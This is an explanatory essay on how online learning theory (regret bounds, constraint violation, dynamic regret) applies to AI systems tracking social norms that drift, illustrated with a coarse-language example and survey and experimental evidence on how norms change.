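# Tracking human norms that drift while an AI system is deployed

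## The problem as a repeated choice under changing rules

An AI system that talks with people or acts for them works within limits on acceptable behaviour. Some of these limits are laws and company rules, and many are social norms, the shared standards of what one may say or do in a given situation. People revise all of them while the system is in use. Online learning, a branch of machine learning theory, studies a closely related problem in which a program must act repeatedly and gets feedback only after each action on how good the action was and whether it broke a rule. The theory gives exact bounds on how badly such a program can do, even when the rules change between actions. However, these bounds depend on assumptions that researchers chose mostly with spam filters, investment portfolios and power grids in mind.

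### Why a system trained once falls behind

Developers commonly teach a language model (a program that produces text) what is acceptable through reinforcement learning from human feedback. They ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a second model to predict those comparisons, and then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The language model continues to reflect these people's judgements after collection ends. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a study of how moral preferences vary over time, reports that developers generally collect such judgements only once.

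Developers get a snapshot of human norms. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) compared models' answers with several waves of survey data and found the closest match with the latest wave, perhaps because the people who supply the feedback are contemporaries of those surveyed. If so, the match will not last, because later surveys will record newer opinions. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) gives the example of remote work, which many industries now accept but which a model trained mainly on text from before the COVID-19 pandemic could still treat as unprofessional. Norms can also become stricter. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, describe a system that has to rank sustainability above other values as public concern for the environment grows.

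Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, calculate how far a slow learner falls behind. In their model, an assistant keeps an estimate M of its user's values V and at each step replaces M with (1 − λ)M + λV, where the learning rate λ lies between 0 and 1. If the values move at a constant speed v, the estimate eventually trails them by a constant v/λ. At the default settings of their simulations, a speed of 0.002 per step and λ = 0.1, the gap is 0.02. With λ = 0.01, it is 0.2. A system trained once has λ = 0, and its gap keeps growing as long as the values drift. These figures describe an idealised assistant, and nobody has measured v for real people in these units, but the gap's dependence on λ is hard to avoid.

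### Norms, preferences and kinds of change

A preference is what one person would rather have. A norm requires people who want to conform provided that others do, and who believe that others will, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*. A norm can therefore break down because people change their beliefs about each other, even if their private tastes stay the same. It can also persist when it conflicts with those tastes. For example, many people who enjoy swearing would not swear in a letter of condolence.

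Training data mixes norms and preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that an annotator who marks one answer as less harmful than another is typically judging both against a standard of harmlessness, regardless of which she would rather read. A model of the problem should represent norms and preferences separately, and a small example can do so.

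Suppose an assistant chooses how coarse its language will be before each reply. The choice is a number x between 0 (only words a newsreader would use) and 1 (no restraint). The loss measures how poorly an action serves its purpose. The assistant's users like informality, so the loss here is −x, which falls as the language gets coarser. A round is one cycle of acting and receiving feedback, and the norm is x ≤ c_t, where c_t is the limit in round t. In standard form, the norm is a constraint function, g_t(x) = x − c_t, which is zero or below when the language is acceptable and above zero when it is not.

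The limit can move in several ways. In *Structure-Dependent Regret and Constraint Violation Bounds for Online Convex Optimization*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) write about electricity and communication networks. They measure the change between rounds by the largest difference between g_t and g_{t+1} at any action. For coarse language, that is |c_{t+1} − c_t|. Under gradual drift, this distance never exceeds some small number δ. Under sparse switching, the limit stays fixed except at K moments, when it may jump, for example when an employer issues a new policy or a scandal makes a joke unacceptable overnight. In a cycle of period P, c_{t+P} always equals c_t, as in an office chat that is looser every Friday afternoon. A cycle causes no lasting change, and a system that treats it as drift will loosen late every Friday and tighten late every Monday.

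With noise, c_t does not change. An annotator who accepts a joke on Tuesday and rejects it on Thursday may have changed her mind, or she may have been tired. *Moral Change or Noise?* argues that whether a system should follow her earlier answer, her later one or neither depends on whether the change was arbitrary or came from new values. Changes in language can also be mistaken for changes in norms. *No Time Like the Present* (2022), a study of automated comment moderation, separates changes in what moderators consider abusive from changes in the comments that arrive, such as new insults and new targets, and treats the second kind as more likely in moderation. Changes in the comments alone can make a filter start to fail, even when the norm has stayed the same.

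### The protocol

Conventional machine learning trains a model first and uses it afterwards. Online learning interleaves the two, and each round runs as follows:

1. The system chooses an action x_t from a fixed set of possible actions, here the interval from 0 to 1.
2. The loss function ℓ_t and the constraint function g_t for that round become known.
3. The system incurs the loss ℓ_t(x_t), and an overshoot equal to g_t(x_t) if that value is positive.
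4. The system uses what it has seen so far to choose x_{t+1}.

Most of the difficulty comes from the order of the first two steps, because the assistant picks x_t knowing the limits only up to c_{t−1}. If the limit then falls below x_t without warning, no update rule could have prevented the breach except one that keeps a margin, which makes the assistant less informal than it could be in every other round.

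The amount the system learns in step 2 varies. Liu and colleagues assume full information, where the system sees the whole function g_t and can work out how any other action would have fared. Under bandit feedback, which is harder, it sees only the value g_t(x_t). In the coarse-language example, that value is still enough to find the limit, because x_t − c_t and x_t together determine c_t. A complaint without the value shows only that the limit is below x_t.

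The protocol contains no statistical assumption about where losses and limits come from. Theorists imagine an adversary who picks them to make the system fail. A guarantee that holds against this adversary also holds when fashions, scandals or elections change the losses and limits, as long as the resulting functions meet the required mathematical conditions.

### Convexity, gradients and projection

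The most important of those conditions is convexity. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside the set. The interval from 0 to c_t is convex. A norm that allowed mild and very strong language but nothing in between would not give a convex set. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph, as with a bowl-shaped curve or a straight line. The gradient of a function at a point gives its slope there and the direction of steepest increase. For the loss −x, the gradient is −1 everywhere. Projecting a point onto a set means moving it to the closest point in the set, so projecting 0.7 onto the interval from 0 to 0.3 gives 0.3.

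These pieces make up online gradient descent, the basic algorithm in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (Hazan, 2019). After each round, the system takes a step against the gradient of the latest loss. If the step leads outside the allowed set, the system projects the result back onto it. The method has a guarantee even if the next loss is nothing like the last one.

### Static regret and what "sublinear" means

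A guarantee about total loss would be hopeless, since an adversary can make every action costly. The theory compares instead. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, introduces the idea with a guessing game: an opponent hides a number y_t between 0 and 1, the player guesses x_t, and the player pays (x_t − y_t)². Static regret is the player's total payment minus the total of the best single guess in hindsight, which serves as the comparator. In general form,

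Regret_T = Σ ℓ_t(x_t) − min_x Σ ℓ_t(x),

with both sums running over all T rounds. In the guessing game the best single guess is the average of all the hidden numbers. A player who always guesses the average so far has a regret of at most 4 + 4 ln T, whatever the opponent does. After 1,000 rounds that is about 32, or 0.03 per round.

Regret of this kind is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so the average per round tends to zero. For online gradient descent, Hazan proves a bound of (3/2)GD√T, where D is the greatest distance between two allowed actions and G is the steepest possible slope. In the coarse-language example with a fixed limit, D and G are at most 1, so regret is at most 15 after 100 rounds and 150 after 10,000, or 0.15 and 0.015 per round. No algorithm can improve on √T in the worst case by more than a constant factor.

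The proof starts from convexity, which implies that the system's extra loss in a round is at most the slope times its distance from the comparator. So whenever the system does worse than the comparator, a step against the gradient moves it closer, apart from an error that depends on the square of the step size. Projection onto a convex set that contains the comparator never increases the distance to it. That distance starts at no more than D and cannot fall below zero, which limits the system's total extra loss, provided the errors stay small. Steps that shrink like 1/√t keep them small enough for the argument to hold.

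When the norm moves, the projection step works only if the comparator lies in every round's allowed set. Liu and colleagues therefore define static regret against the best single action that is acceptable in all T rounds. For coarse language, that action is the lowest limit in any round.

Sublinear regret is a weaker guarantee than it may sound. Suppose the hidden number in the guessing game is 0 for 500 rounds and 1 for the next 500. The best single guess is 0.5, which gives a total loss of 250, so a player can have a loss of roughly 250 and next to no regret. A player who repeated the last number would have a total loss of little more than 1. Sublinear overshoot has a similar weakness, since a total that grows like √T allows 100 breaches of size 1 in 10,000 rounds.

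### Five rounds by hand

The assistant starts at x = 0.5. After each round it raises x by 0.1, a step against the gradient, and then projects the result onto the interval from 0 to the limit it has just seen. The limit tightens in round 3 and loosens in round 4.

| Round | Action x_t | Limit c_t | Loss | Overshoot | After the step | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
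| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The total loss is −2.4 and the total overshoot is 0.3. The best action acceptable in all five rounds is 0.3, with a total loss of −1.5, so the static regret is −2.4 + 1.5 = −0.9. This negative regret overstates how well the assistant did. A third of it is the informality that the assistant gained by breaking the norm in round 3. The other 0.6 arises because one strict round limits the comparator to 0.3 throughout. A comparator that moved with the limit would have had a total loss of −2.5, but guarantees against moving comparators weaken as their path length, the total distance they travel, increases.

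Tightening and loosening the limit also cause different problems. The drop to 0.3 caused an immediate breach, which the assistant corrected one round later. The rise to 0.5 caused no breach, but the assistant's language was stiffer than necessary for two rounds while x climbed back in steps of 0.1. An assistant that jumped straight to each new limit would have recovered sooner, but it would also have jumped after every false report of a new limit.

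### Five assumptions

The example works because it takes several things for granted about norms and about the people who hold them.

1. People can write the norm down as a constraint function, preferably a convex one. A scale from 0 to 1 makes this look easy. Tzeng and Dignum mention a sarcastic meme that some people find funny and others offensive, and there is no single c_t for it until somebody decides whose reaction counts.

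2. Norms move slowly. *Online Learning under Adversarial Nonlinear Constraints* (2023) gives a method with √T regret whose actions converge to the latest acceptable set, provided that the change in the constraint from round to round shrinks like 1/t. In round 1,000 the limit may then move about a thousandth as far as in round 1. A running average of past limits satisfies the condition automatically, but a system that follows the average may be following a norm that nobody holds any more. Surveys of changing opinion are the natural check on whether real norms are anything like this calm.

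3. The system can observe its breaches. A user who winces and closes the window has reported no value of g_t. Feedback can also be selective, as with the spam filter in Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi's foreword to Orabona, which hears from users only about messages that reach the inbox. An assistant that stays well below the limit may likewise never hear that the limit has risen.

4. An acceptable action exists. Liu and colleagues require one action that satisfies every round's constraint with some margin ξ to spare. Perfectly clean language does this as long as no limit falls below ξ. If people also come to find stiffness rude, the norm acquires a lower limit, and a minimum of 0.4 in one year with a maximum of 0.3 in another leaves no action that is acceptable in both.

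5. The system does not itself cause the movement. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, uses the term "performative target shift" for the opposite case, in which an AI system's actions influence the values by which people later judge it. If millions of people read replies at 0.6 every day, 0.6 may begin to sound ordinary, and c_t rises because of x_t. Hazan notes that the regret bound for online gradient descent holds even when losses depend on the system's earlier actions, so the inequality survives. Its meaning suffers, because the comparator's total rests on limits that the system's own conduct helped to set. Had the assistant stayed at 0.3 from the start, the later limits might have been different ones.

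## How fast social norms change

Researchers can use surveys to check whether norms change slowly, at least for norms about people. They need two surveys, years apart, with the same questions about ordinary conduct and similar groups of respondents, and such pairs are rare. Large international surveys have long covered contested issues such as abortion, but researchers have paid less attention to whether it is acceptable to swear in an office or sing on a bus.

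### Twenty years of everyday norms

For *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025), Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies between July 2023 and May 2024. The survey covered 150 norms, each defined as the appropriateness of one of 15 behaviours (including arguing, cursing, flirting and crying) in one of 10 situations (including a funeral, a job interview, a library and a party). Each participant rated a random selection of these on a six-point scale from "extremely inappropriate" to "extremely appropriate", so two ratings can differ by at most 5 points. The average norm received about 5,560 ratings.

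Twelve of the behaviours and all ten situations came from a survey that Gelfand and colleagues ran between 2000 and 2003. The overlap allows a comparison of 120 norms in 26 of the 90 societies. The main results cover the 22 of those societies that the team had committed in advance to analysing.

Norms became slightly more permissive overall, with ratings rising by 0.03 points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.05), less than 1% of the scale. Individual behaviours changed more, some becoming more acceptable and others less. Ratings for crying rose by 0.56 points, with increases in all 22 societies. Ratings also rose for listening to music on headphones (0.48), eating (0.28) and reading a newspaper (0.20). They fell for flirting (0.34), arguing (0.31) and laughing out loud (0.19), and changed by no more than 0.07 for kissing, talking, singing and bargaining. Even the largest of these shifts,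 for crying, was only about half a percent of the scale per year.

To explain the changes, the team asked participants what the main problem would be for someone who disapproved of each behaviour, with options including that it was vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking in sense. Ratings tended to fall for behaviours that many people called inconsiderate (a coefficient of −0.15) and for those that many called vulgar (−0.08). The researchers had predicted the fall for inconsiderate behaviours, but they had expected ratings to rise for vulgar ones, because they thought people would care less about purity as societies grew more individualistic. They now suggest, plausibly but after seeing the data, that people have come to see vulgarity as a way of offending others, and so as a kind of harm.

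Cursing, the behaviour closest to the coarse-language example, does not fit the trend across the twelve behaviours well. The researchers mention it as a vulgar behaviour that people have come to tolerate less, but in their data its average change was +0.09, with a rise in 13 of the 22 societies. The standard deviation between societies was 0.34, nearly four times the average change, so an assistant that serves several countries might have to raise its limit in one and lower it in another.

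Everyday norms also vary less over time than by place and occasion. Kimmo Eriksson, one of the study's lead authors, says in Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* that the greatest variation is between situations. People everywhere accept headphones on the street and object to them at a funeral. An assistant will probably make a worse mistake by treating a condolence letter as office banter than by using office banter that is twenty years out of date.

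The comparison has several weaknesses. It rests on two dates, so it can't show whether crying became more acceptable gradually, in one jump around the pandemic, or after a dip. The 2023–2024 participants were a convenience sample with an average age of 27, and more than half were students. The analysis adjusts for age and gender but not for other differences between the earlier and later participants. Some of the behaviours have also changed. Someone wearing headphones on a bus today may be in a meeting, whereas in 2001 they were almost certainly listening to music.

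### A long rise and a partial reversal

Annual polls show in more detail how opinion changes over time. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports one of the largest recorded shifts in US opinion. In 1996, 27% of adults thought same-sex marriage should be legal. By 2022 the figure was 71%, an average gain of 1.7 percentage points a year. Support stayed at 71% in 2023, fell to 69% in 2024 and was 65% in May 2026.

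The latest poll reached 1,001 adults and had a margin of error of 4 points, according to Star Observer's *Support For Same-Sex Marriage Drops In The US After Years Of Growth* (2026). If the 2022 poll was about as precise, the margin on the difference between the two polls is nearly 6 points, which the six-point fall only just exceeds. Each yearly change since 2023 is too small to be meaningful on its own, but answers to other questions shifted in the same direction. The share of Americans who consider gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable rose from 40% in 2001 to 71% in 2022, dropped to 64% within a year and is now 62%.

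PRRI, a second polling organisation, found a sharper turn on a related question. According to its *Support for LGBTQ Rights in 2026* (2026), the share of Americans who favour laws protecting gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender people from discrimination in jobs, housing and public accommodations rose from 71% in 2015, when PRRI first asked, to 80% in 2022, then fell to 68% in 2026.

A system that extrapolated past trends would have missed these changes of direction. Extending Gallup's 1996–2022 trend to 2026 gives 78%, which is 13 points too high. Keeping the 2022 value would have given an error of 6 points. The method in *Online Learning under Adversarial Nonlinear Constraints* also requires change to slow over time, and the series show no sign of that.

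The national figures also average over groups that moved apart. Gallup found that support for same-sex marriage among Republicans fell from 55% in 2022 to 37% in 2026. Support fell six points among independents, to 67%, and stayed at 87% among Democrats. PRRI found that the gap between Democrats and Republicans on discrimination laws grew from 17 points in 2015 to 36 points in 2026. An assistant that tracked the national average on same-sex marriage would have moved away from Democrats, whose views had not changed, and shifted only a third as far as Republicans did.

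### How a population changes when its members do not

In 1972 more than 40% of US adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later so few people held this view that the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, dropped the question. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, use this example to introduce two explanations of how opinion changes. Either people changed their minds, or those who held the old view died and younger people who had never held it took their place, a process sociologists call cohort replacement.

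Social norms can change even if nobody changes their mind, because the adult population turns over. Suppose that each year 2% of adults die and the same number of young people turn 18. If 30% of those who die approve of something and 80% of those who turn 18 do, approval among adults rises by 0.02 × 50, or one percentage point a year. If everyone who died disapproved and everyone who turned 18 approved, approval would rise by two points a year, the most that turnover at this rate could produce.

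Support for same-sex marriage rose at 1.7 points a year for 26 years. On the same assumption about turnover, generational replacement alone could have produced that rise only if each arriving generation had been about 85 points more supportive than the departing one throughout. Lee and Mutz (2018) followed a nationally representative group of Americans from 2008 to 2016 and likewise conclude, in *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage*, that opinion moved too fast for replacement to be the only cause.

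The recent fall is even harder to explain by replacement. Turnover of 2% a year replaces 8% of adults in four years, so it could not have lowered PRRI's figure by 12 points even if every departing adult had been in favour and every new one against. Lee and Mutz note that younger Americans are more accepting, so replacement should have raised support. Sampling error aside, many people must have changed their minds. Support among Republicans could also have fallen because supporters of same-sex marriage left the party or opponents joined it, without anyone changing their view on marriage.

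To separate the two processes directly, researchers need a panel, a survey that returns to the same people. Kiley and Vaisey used panels from the General Social Survey in which each person answered the same questions three times over four years, between 2006 and 2014. They compared two models of how a person arrives at an answer y_t in wave t:

- Active updating: y_t = y_{t−1} + ν_t
- Settled dispositions: y_t = U + ν_t

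Here ν_t is whatever influences the person at the time, such as a news story or a bad mood, and U is a lasting disposition. Under active updating, the influence becomes part of the starting point for the next answer, so the change persists, whereas under settled dispositions the person returns to U.

The models make different predictions about the third wave. If people update, the second answer is the best guide to the third, and the first answer adds nothing. If their dispositions are settled, the first two answers are equally informative, and the best guide is their average. Kiley and Vaisey put both possibilities into one equation,

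E(y_3) = α + β[φy_2 + (1 − φ)y_1],

where β measures how predictable the answers are and φ how much of the prediction comes from the second wave. A φ of 0.5 points to settled dispositions, and values closer to 1 point to updating.

The researchers found no evidence of updating for 75 of the 183 survey items, about 40%. Most values of φ lay between 0.5 and 0.6. In one example, 2,259 people said in each of three waves whether a woman pregnant from rape should be able to have a legal abortion, and 257 of them changed their answer between the first and second waves. If all of these changes had been temporary or mistaken, about half of the 257, or 129 people, would still have given the new answer in the third wave by chance, but 147 did. The extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, are the evidence of lasting change, and this item had a higher φ than three quarters of the others. No item showed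 lasting change in more than 5% of the sample.

Gay rights were an exception. All six questions about them showed updating, and the one on marriage was among the strongest. Leading politicians were changing their positions in those years, and the issue was constantly in the news. Opinion on legalising marijuana also shifted considerably at around the same time. Kiley and Vaisey found little updating there and attribute the shift mainly to cohort replacement, so trends that look alike in a poll can have different causes.

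Their method misses shifts that everyone shares, which matters for tracking norms. If everybody became slightly more tolerant between waves, the constant α would absorb the change and φ would not reflect it. Errors in people's answers also pull φ towards 0.5, and four years is a short time to observe someone changing. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) contrasts such findings from short panels with growing evidence that people do change after major life transitions, and uses six long-running panels to test a model that allows for both early imprinting and later change. Still, *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* describes general agreement in the field that lasting change in adulthood is uncommon for most attitudes, though people sometimes shift substantially.

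How a norm changes affects whom a developer should ask about it. When a norm changes through cohort replacement, a fixed group of annotators will keep giving the same answers while the population's views shift, so the developer would have to recruit new annotators; consulting the same ones more often would not help. When individuals change their minds, as many did about same-sex marriage, the same annotators could reveal the change. The users of an AI system may also turn over much faster than a national population. If teenagers take up an assistant that office workers used before, the norm among its users can change within months, even if nobody in either group changes their mind.

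### Conventions that tip

The polls discussed so far moved by a few points a year. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, produced much faster change in an experiment. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired people at random, and both partners typed a name for a pictured face. Partners earned money if the names matched and lost money otherwise. Participants saw only their own choices and their partners', and had no reason to care what the whole group did. Every group still settled quickly on a single name.

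The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. They ran five pairs of groups, with confederates making up less than 25% of one group in each pair and at least 25% of the other. When confederates made up less than 25%, an average of 6% of the ordinary participants were using the new name at the end. With 25% to 27% confederates, between 72% and 100% of them were, and with 31%, all of them were. The groups in one pair differed by a single confederate, and the new name caught on only in the group with the extra one.

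The researchers' explanation is that people choose the name that has worked best with the partners they remember, which in this experiment meant roughly the last nine to thirteen. A few encounters with the new name do not make switching worthwhile. Once they are frequent enough, some people switch, and each switch makes the new name more common for everyone else. A model based on this rule correctly predicted 80% of participants' choices and put the tipping point at 24.3% for large populations. Longer memories raise the threshold, though in the model it stays well below half.

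Centola and colleagues warn against treating 25% as a universal figure. Earlier theoretical work had suggested 10%, and observational studies of women in leadership had suggested 30% to 40%. A name for a stranger's face also has no moral significance, and people are usually more attached to their norms. When the researchers gave the people in their model a bias towards the old convention, a slightly larger minority could still overturn it, but that result comes from a simulation.

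The largest minority that failed to change its group's convention made up 21% of the group, and the smallest that succeeded made up 25%. Just below the threshold, a few people adopted the new name and then went back to the old one, which an observer would reasonably have taken for noise. For a system that tracks norms, a long stable period is therefore poor evidence that the next change will be small. The experiment fits a model of sparse switching, in which norms change rarely and abruptly, better than one of gradual drift.

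### When people change their minds about each other

A norm can also change suddenly while private opinions stay the same, because it depends partly on what people believe about one another. In June 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Obergefell v. Hodges* that same-sex couples had a right to marry. Tankard and Paluck (2017) studied the reaction in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, using an experiment before the ruling and a survey that tracked one group of people before and after it.

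The Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms* describes an experiment in which some participants read an invented "expert panel" opinion that a ruling in favour of same-sex marriage was very likely, and others read that it was very unlikely. Those who expected a favourable ruling thought that more Americans supported same-sex marriage, and were more supportive themselves.

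The real ruling had a narrower effect. The researchers questioned 1,063 people in five waves from March 2015 until late July, four weeks after the decision. Personal opinions did not shift, but estimates of other people's support rose sharply straight after the ruling, among both liberals and conservatives. The research group wrote in *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?* (Behavioral Scientist) that this jump was twice as large as the rise in personal support over the previous 15 years. A developer who had asked users only for their own views would have detected no change that summer.

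The same group's later work on abortion suggests that a system should not rely on court decisions to track norms. In May 2022, someone leaked a draft of the Supreme Court's decision in *Dobbs v. Jackson*, which would end the constitutional right to abortion. Among the about 3,000 people the researchers had been following, personal opinions again held steady, but people came to believe that more Americans supported legal abortion. This shift ran against the court's decision and was half the size of the one after *Obergefell*. The group thinks that people responded mainly to the visible public reaction, which was celebration in 2015 and largely protest in 2022. A system that assumed a court's decision reflected the new norm would have updated correctly after *Obergefell* but in the wrong direction after the *Dobbs* leak.

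### Speed and form compared

| Case | Measured change | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Crying, 22 societies | +0.56 on a 5-point range in about 20 years | Lasting, path between the two dates unknown |
| Flirting, 22 societies | −0.34 on the same range | Lasting, path unknown |
| Cursing, 22 societies | +0.09 on the same range | Nearly stable on average, direction differs by society |
| US support for legal same-sex marriage | +44 points in 26 years, then −6 in three | Gradual, then partly reversing |
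| Same, Republicans only | −18 points in four years | Reversing |
| US support for LGBTQ nondiscrimination laws | +9 points in seven years, then −12 in four | Fully reversing |
| Names in the laboratory, minority under 25% | 6% adoption on average | Stable |
| Names in the laboratory, minority of 25% or more | 72–100% adoption within the experiment | Sudden |
| Perceived support for same-sex marriage, 2015 | Twice the previous 15 years' rise in personal support | Sudden |
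| Perceived support for legal abortion, 2022 | Half the size of the 2015 jump | Sudden, against the ruling |

None of the cases is cyclical, but these measurements were unlikely to reveal a short cycle. A poll taken every May cannot detect a norm that relaxes every Friday or every December. The rows also measure different things. Gallup and PRRI asked people about their own views on the law, which are closer to preferences than to norms. Only the two rows on perceived support measure what people think others believe. The amount of change per round depends on how often the system acts, and an assistant that answers thousands of people a day goes through many rounds in a year.

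### What the surveys leave out about AI

None of these researchers asked how an AI system should behave. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues asked about people who share a bus or a library with others, and the setting strongly affects whether a behaviour seems inconsiderate. An assistant's reply often has a single reader, who may have asked for the cursing. People may also hold a machine to a stricter or looser standard than a colleague, and we cannot tell which from ratings of human cursing.

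The 2023–2024 survey included mobile phone use, but the 2000–2003 survey did not, so comparing them cannot show how that norm changed as phones became universal. Norms for AI assistants also lack a baseline, and a series that starts now will take years to show a trend.

Yearly survey answers about AI behaviour will be hard to interpret, because the assistants that people are judging will have changed. Kiley and Vaisey found this problem with a question about confidence in the executive branch of the US government. In the panel that spanned the change of president between 2008 and 2010, φ was 0.95, which looks as if people had thoroughly updated their opinions, but they were judging a different administration after the change. In a later panel, with one president throughout, φ was 0.57. A yearly question about whether an AI assistant should give medical advice would likewise refer to a different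 assistant each time, and growing approval might mean only that the advice had improved. Researchers could avoid this problem by showing people the same written replies every year, but they would then learn nothing about behaviour that no assistant had shown when the series began.

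## Dynamic regret: the cost of following a moving target

A system can have zero static regret while it follows a norm that people have abandoned. In the coarse-language example, treat c_t as the level of coarseness that people expect in round t, and let the loss be |x − c_t|, the distance between the assistant's language and that level. Being too stiff then adds as much loss as being too coarse, and there is no separate constraint. Suppose people expect 0.2 for 900 rounds and 0.8 for the next 100, and the assistant uses 0.2 throughout. Its total loss is 60, because it is 0.6 away from the norm in each of the last 100 rounds. The best single action in hindsight is also 0.2, which matches the norm in 900 of the 1,000 rounds, so the static regret is zero.

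The best single action can even be wrong in every round, as the guess of 0.5 was in the guessing game where the hidden number changed halfway through. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013) use essentially the same example in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* to show that a system with no static regret can still lose T/4 more over T rounds than one that switched once.

### Comparing with a sequence

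Dynamic regret replaces the single best action with a sequence of actions u_1, …, u_T:

Regret_T(u_1, …, u_T) = Σ ℓ_t(x_t) − Σ ℓ_t(u_t).

If every u_t is the same, dynamic regret is regret against a fixed action, as before. In the first example, the sequence that uses 0.2 for 900 rounds and then 0.8 has no loss, so the assistant's dynamic regret against it is 60.

*Adaptivity and Non-stationarity* (2021) distinguishes two versions of dynamic regret. Worst-case dynamic regret compares the system with the best action for each round. A universal guarantee holds for every comparator sequence at once. Zhang, Lu and Zhou (2018), in *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments*, prefer the universal version because the best action for each round may only reflect noise. If people always expect 0.5 but report 0.3 or 0.7 depending on their mood, the worst-case comparator jumps between the reports,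 and a system that tried to match it would be following their moods. A universal guarantee also covers the comparator that stays at 0.5.

No system can have low dynamic regret against every sequence. If a coin toss decides whether people expect 0 or 1 in each round, any action has an average loss of 0.5, while a comparator that matches every toss has zero loss. After 1,000 rounds, the expected regret is 500. Useful bounds therefore depend on how much the comparator or the losses change between rounds.

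### Three measures of movement

- Path length, P_T = Σ |u_t − u_{t−1}|, is the distance that the comparator travels.
- Total change in the losses, V_T = Σ max_x |ℓ_t(x) − ℓ_{t−1}(x)|, adds up the largest change at any action from each round to the next.
- The number of switches is the number of times the comparator changes at all.

When the loss is |x − c_t| and the comparator follows c_t, path length and total loss change are equal. Sequences with the same path length can still have very different numbers of switches. A single jump from 0.2 to 0.8 and a climb between the same values in 600 steps of 0.001 both have a path length of 0.6, but the jump is one switch and the climb is 600.

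Path length can also be large when the total loss change is small, or the other way around, as Jadbabaie, Rakhlin and colleagues (2015) show with two small examples in *Online Optimization*. *Bandits in Flux* (2026) adapts these examples to losses between 0 and 1. Suppose an assistant chooses between two greetings in each of 1,000 rounds. If one greeting has a loss of 0 and the other 0.001, and they swap losses after every round, the best greeting changes 999 times. The path length is as large as it can be, but the losses change by less than 1 in total, and a wrong choice hardly matters. If instead the formal greeting always has a loss of 0 and the casual one alternates between 1 and 0.5, the losses change by about 500 in total, but the path length is zero because the formal greeting is always best.

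A bound on path length does limit how many switches a good approximation needs. In *From Switching to Dynamic Regret*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) replace a drifting comparator with a staircase that stays still until the comparator is more than ε away, then jumps to it. Each jump covers at least ε, so there are at most P_T/ε jumps. With ε = 0.1, the climb of 600 steps becomes at most six jumps, and the staircase is never more than 0.1 from the original. A method designed for sparse switching can therefore handle gradual drift too. The plain staircase gives weaker bounds than the best available, but a randomised staircase that matches the drifting comparator on average recovers the best bounds, up to logarithmic factors.

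### The bound for gradient descent, line by line

With a constant step size η, online gradient descent moves from x_t to x_t − η∇_t and then projects onto the action set. Here ∇_t is the gradient of ℓ_t at x_t, D is again the width of the action set, and G is the steepest possible slope. The symbol ‖ ‖ denotes length, which for a single number is its absolute value. Zinkevich proved the first dynamic regret bound for this method in 2003. The proof below follows a version by Zhang and colleagues that has a smaller constant.

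1. Because the loss is convex, the excess loss in a round is at most the slope times the distance: ℓ_t(x_t) − ℓ_t(u_t) ≤ ∇_t · (x_t − u_t).

2. Let y_{t+1} = x_t − η∇_t be the point before projection. Expanding the square gives ‖y_{t+1} − u_t‖² = ‖x_t − u_t‖² − 2η∇_t · (x_t − u_t) + η²‖∇_t‖².

3. Solving for the product, and using the fact that ‖∇_t‖ is at most G, gives ∇_t · (x_t − u_t) ≤ (‖x_t − u_t‖² − ‖y_{t+1} − u_t‖²)/(2η) + ηG²/2.

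4. Projection never increases the distance to u_t, which lies inside the action set. So x_{t+1} can take the place of y_{t+1}: ℓ_t(x_t) − ℓ_t(u_t) ≤ (‖x_t − u_t‖² − ‖x_{t+1} − u_t‖²)/(2η) + ηG²/2.

5. In the next round the comparator is u_{t+1}. Moving it changes its distance from x_{t+1} by at most ‖u_{t+1} − u_t‖, and neither distance exceeds D. Since a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b), the squared distance grows by at most 2D‖u_{t+1} − u_t‖. Hence −‖x_{t+1} − u_t‖² ≤ −‖x_{t+1} − u_{t+1}‖² + 2D‖u_{t+1} − u_t‖.

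6. Now add up all the rounds, with u_{T+1} = u_T. The squared distances cancel in pairs, except for the first, which is at most D², and the last, which has a minus sign and can only help. The movements add up to 2D·P_T.

The result is

Regret_T(u_1, …, u_T) ≤ (D² + 2D·P_T)/(2η) + ηG²T/2.

A larger step size η shrinks the first term, because the system catches up with the comparator sooner, but it increases the second, because the system reacts more strongly to all feedback, including misleading feedback. The bound is smallest when η = √(D² + 2D·P_T)/(G√T), where it equals G√(T(D² + 2D·P_T)).

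For example, let D = G = 1, T = 10,000 and P_T = 12, so the comparator crosses the whole scale twelve times. The best step size is η = 0.05, which gives a bound of 500, or 0.05 per round. A developer who expected no movement would set η = 0.01, which raises the bound to 1,300.

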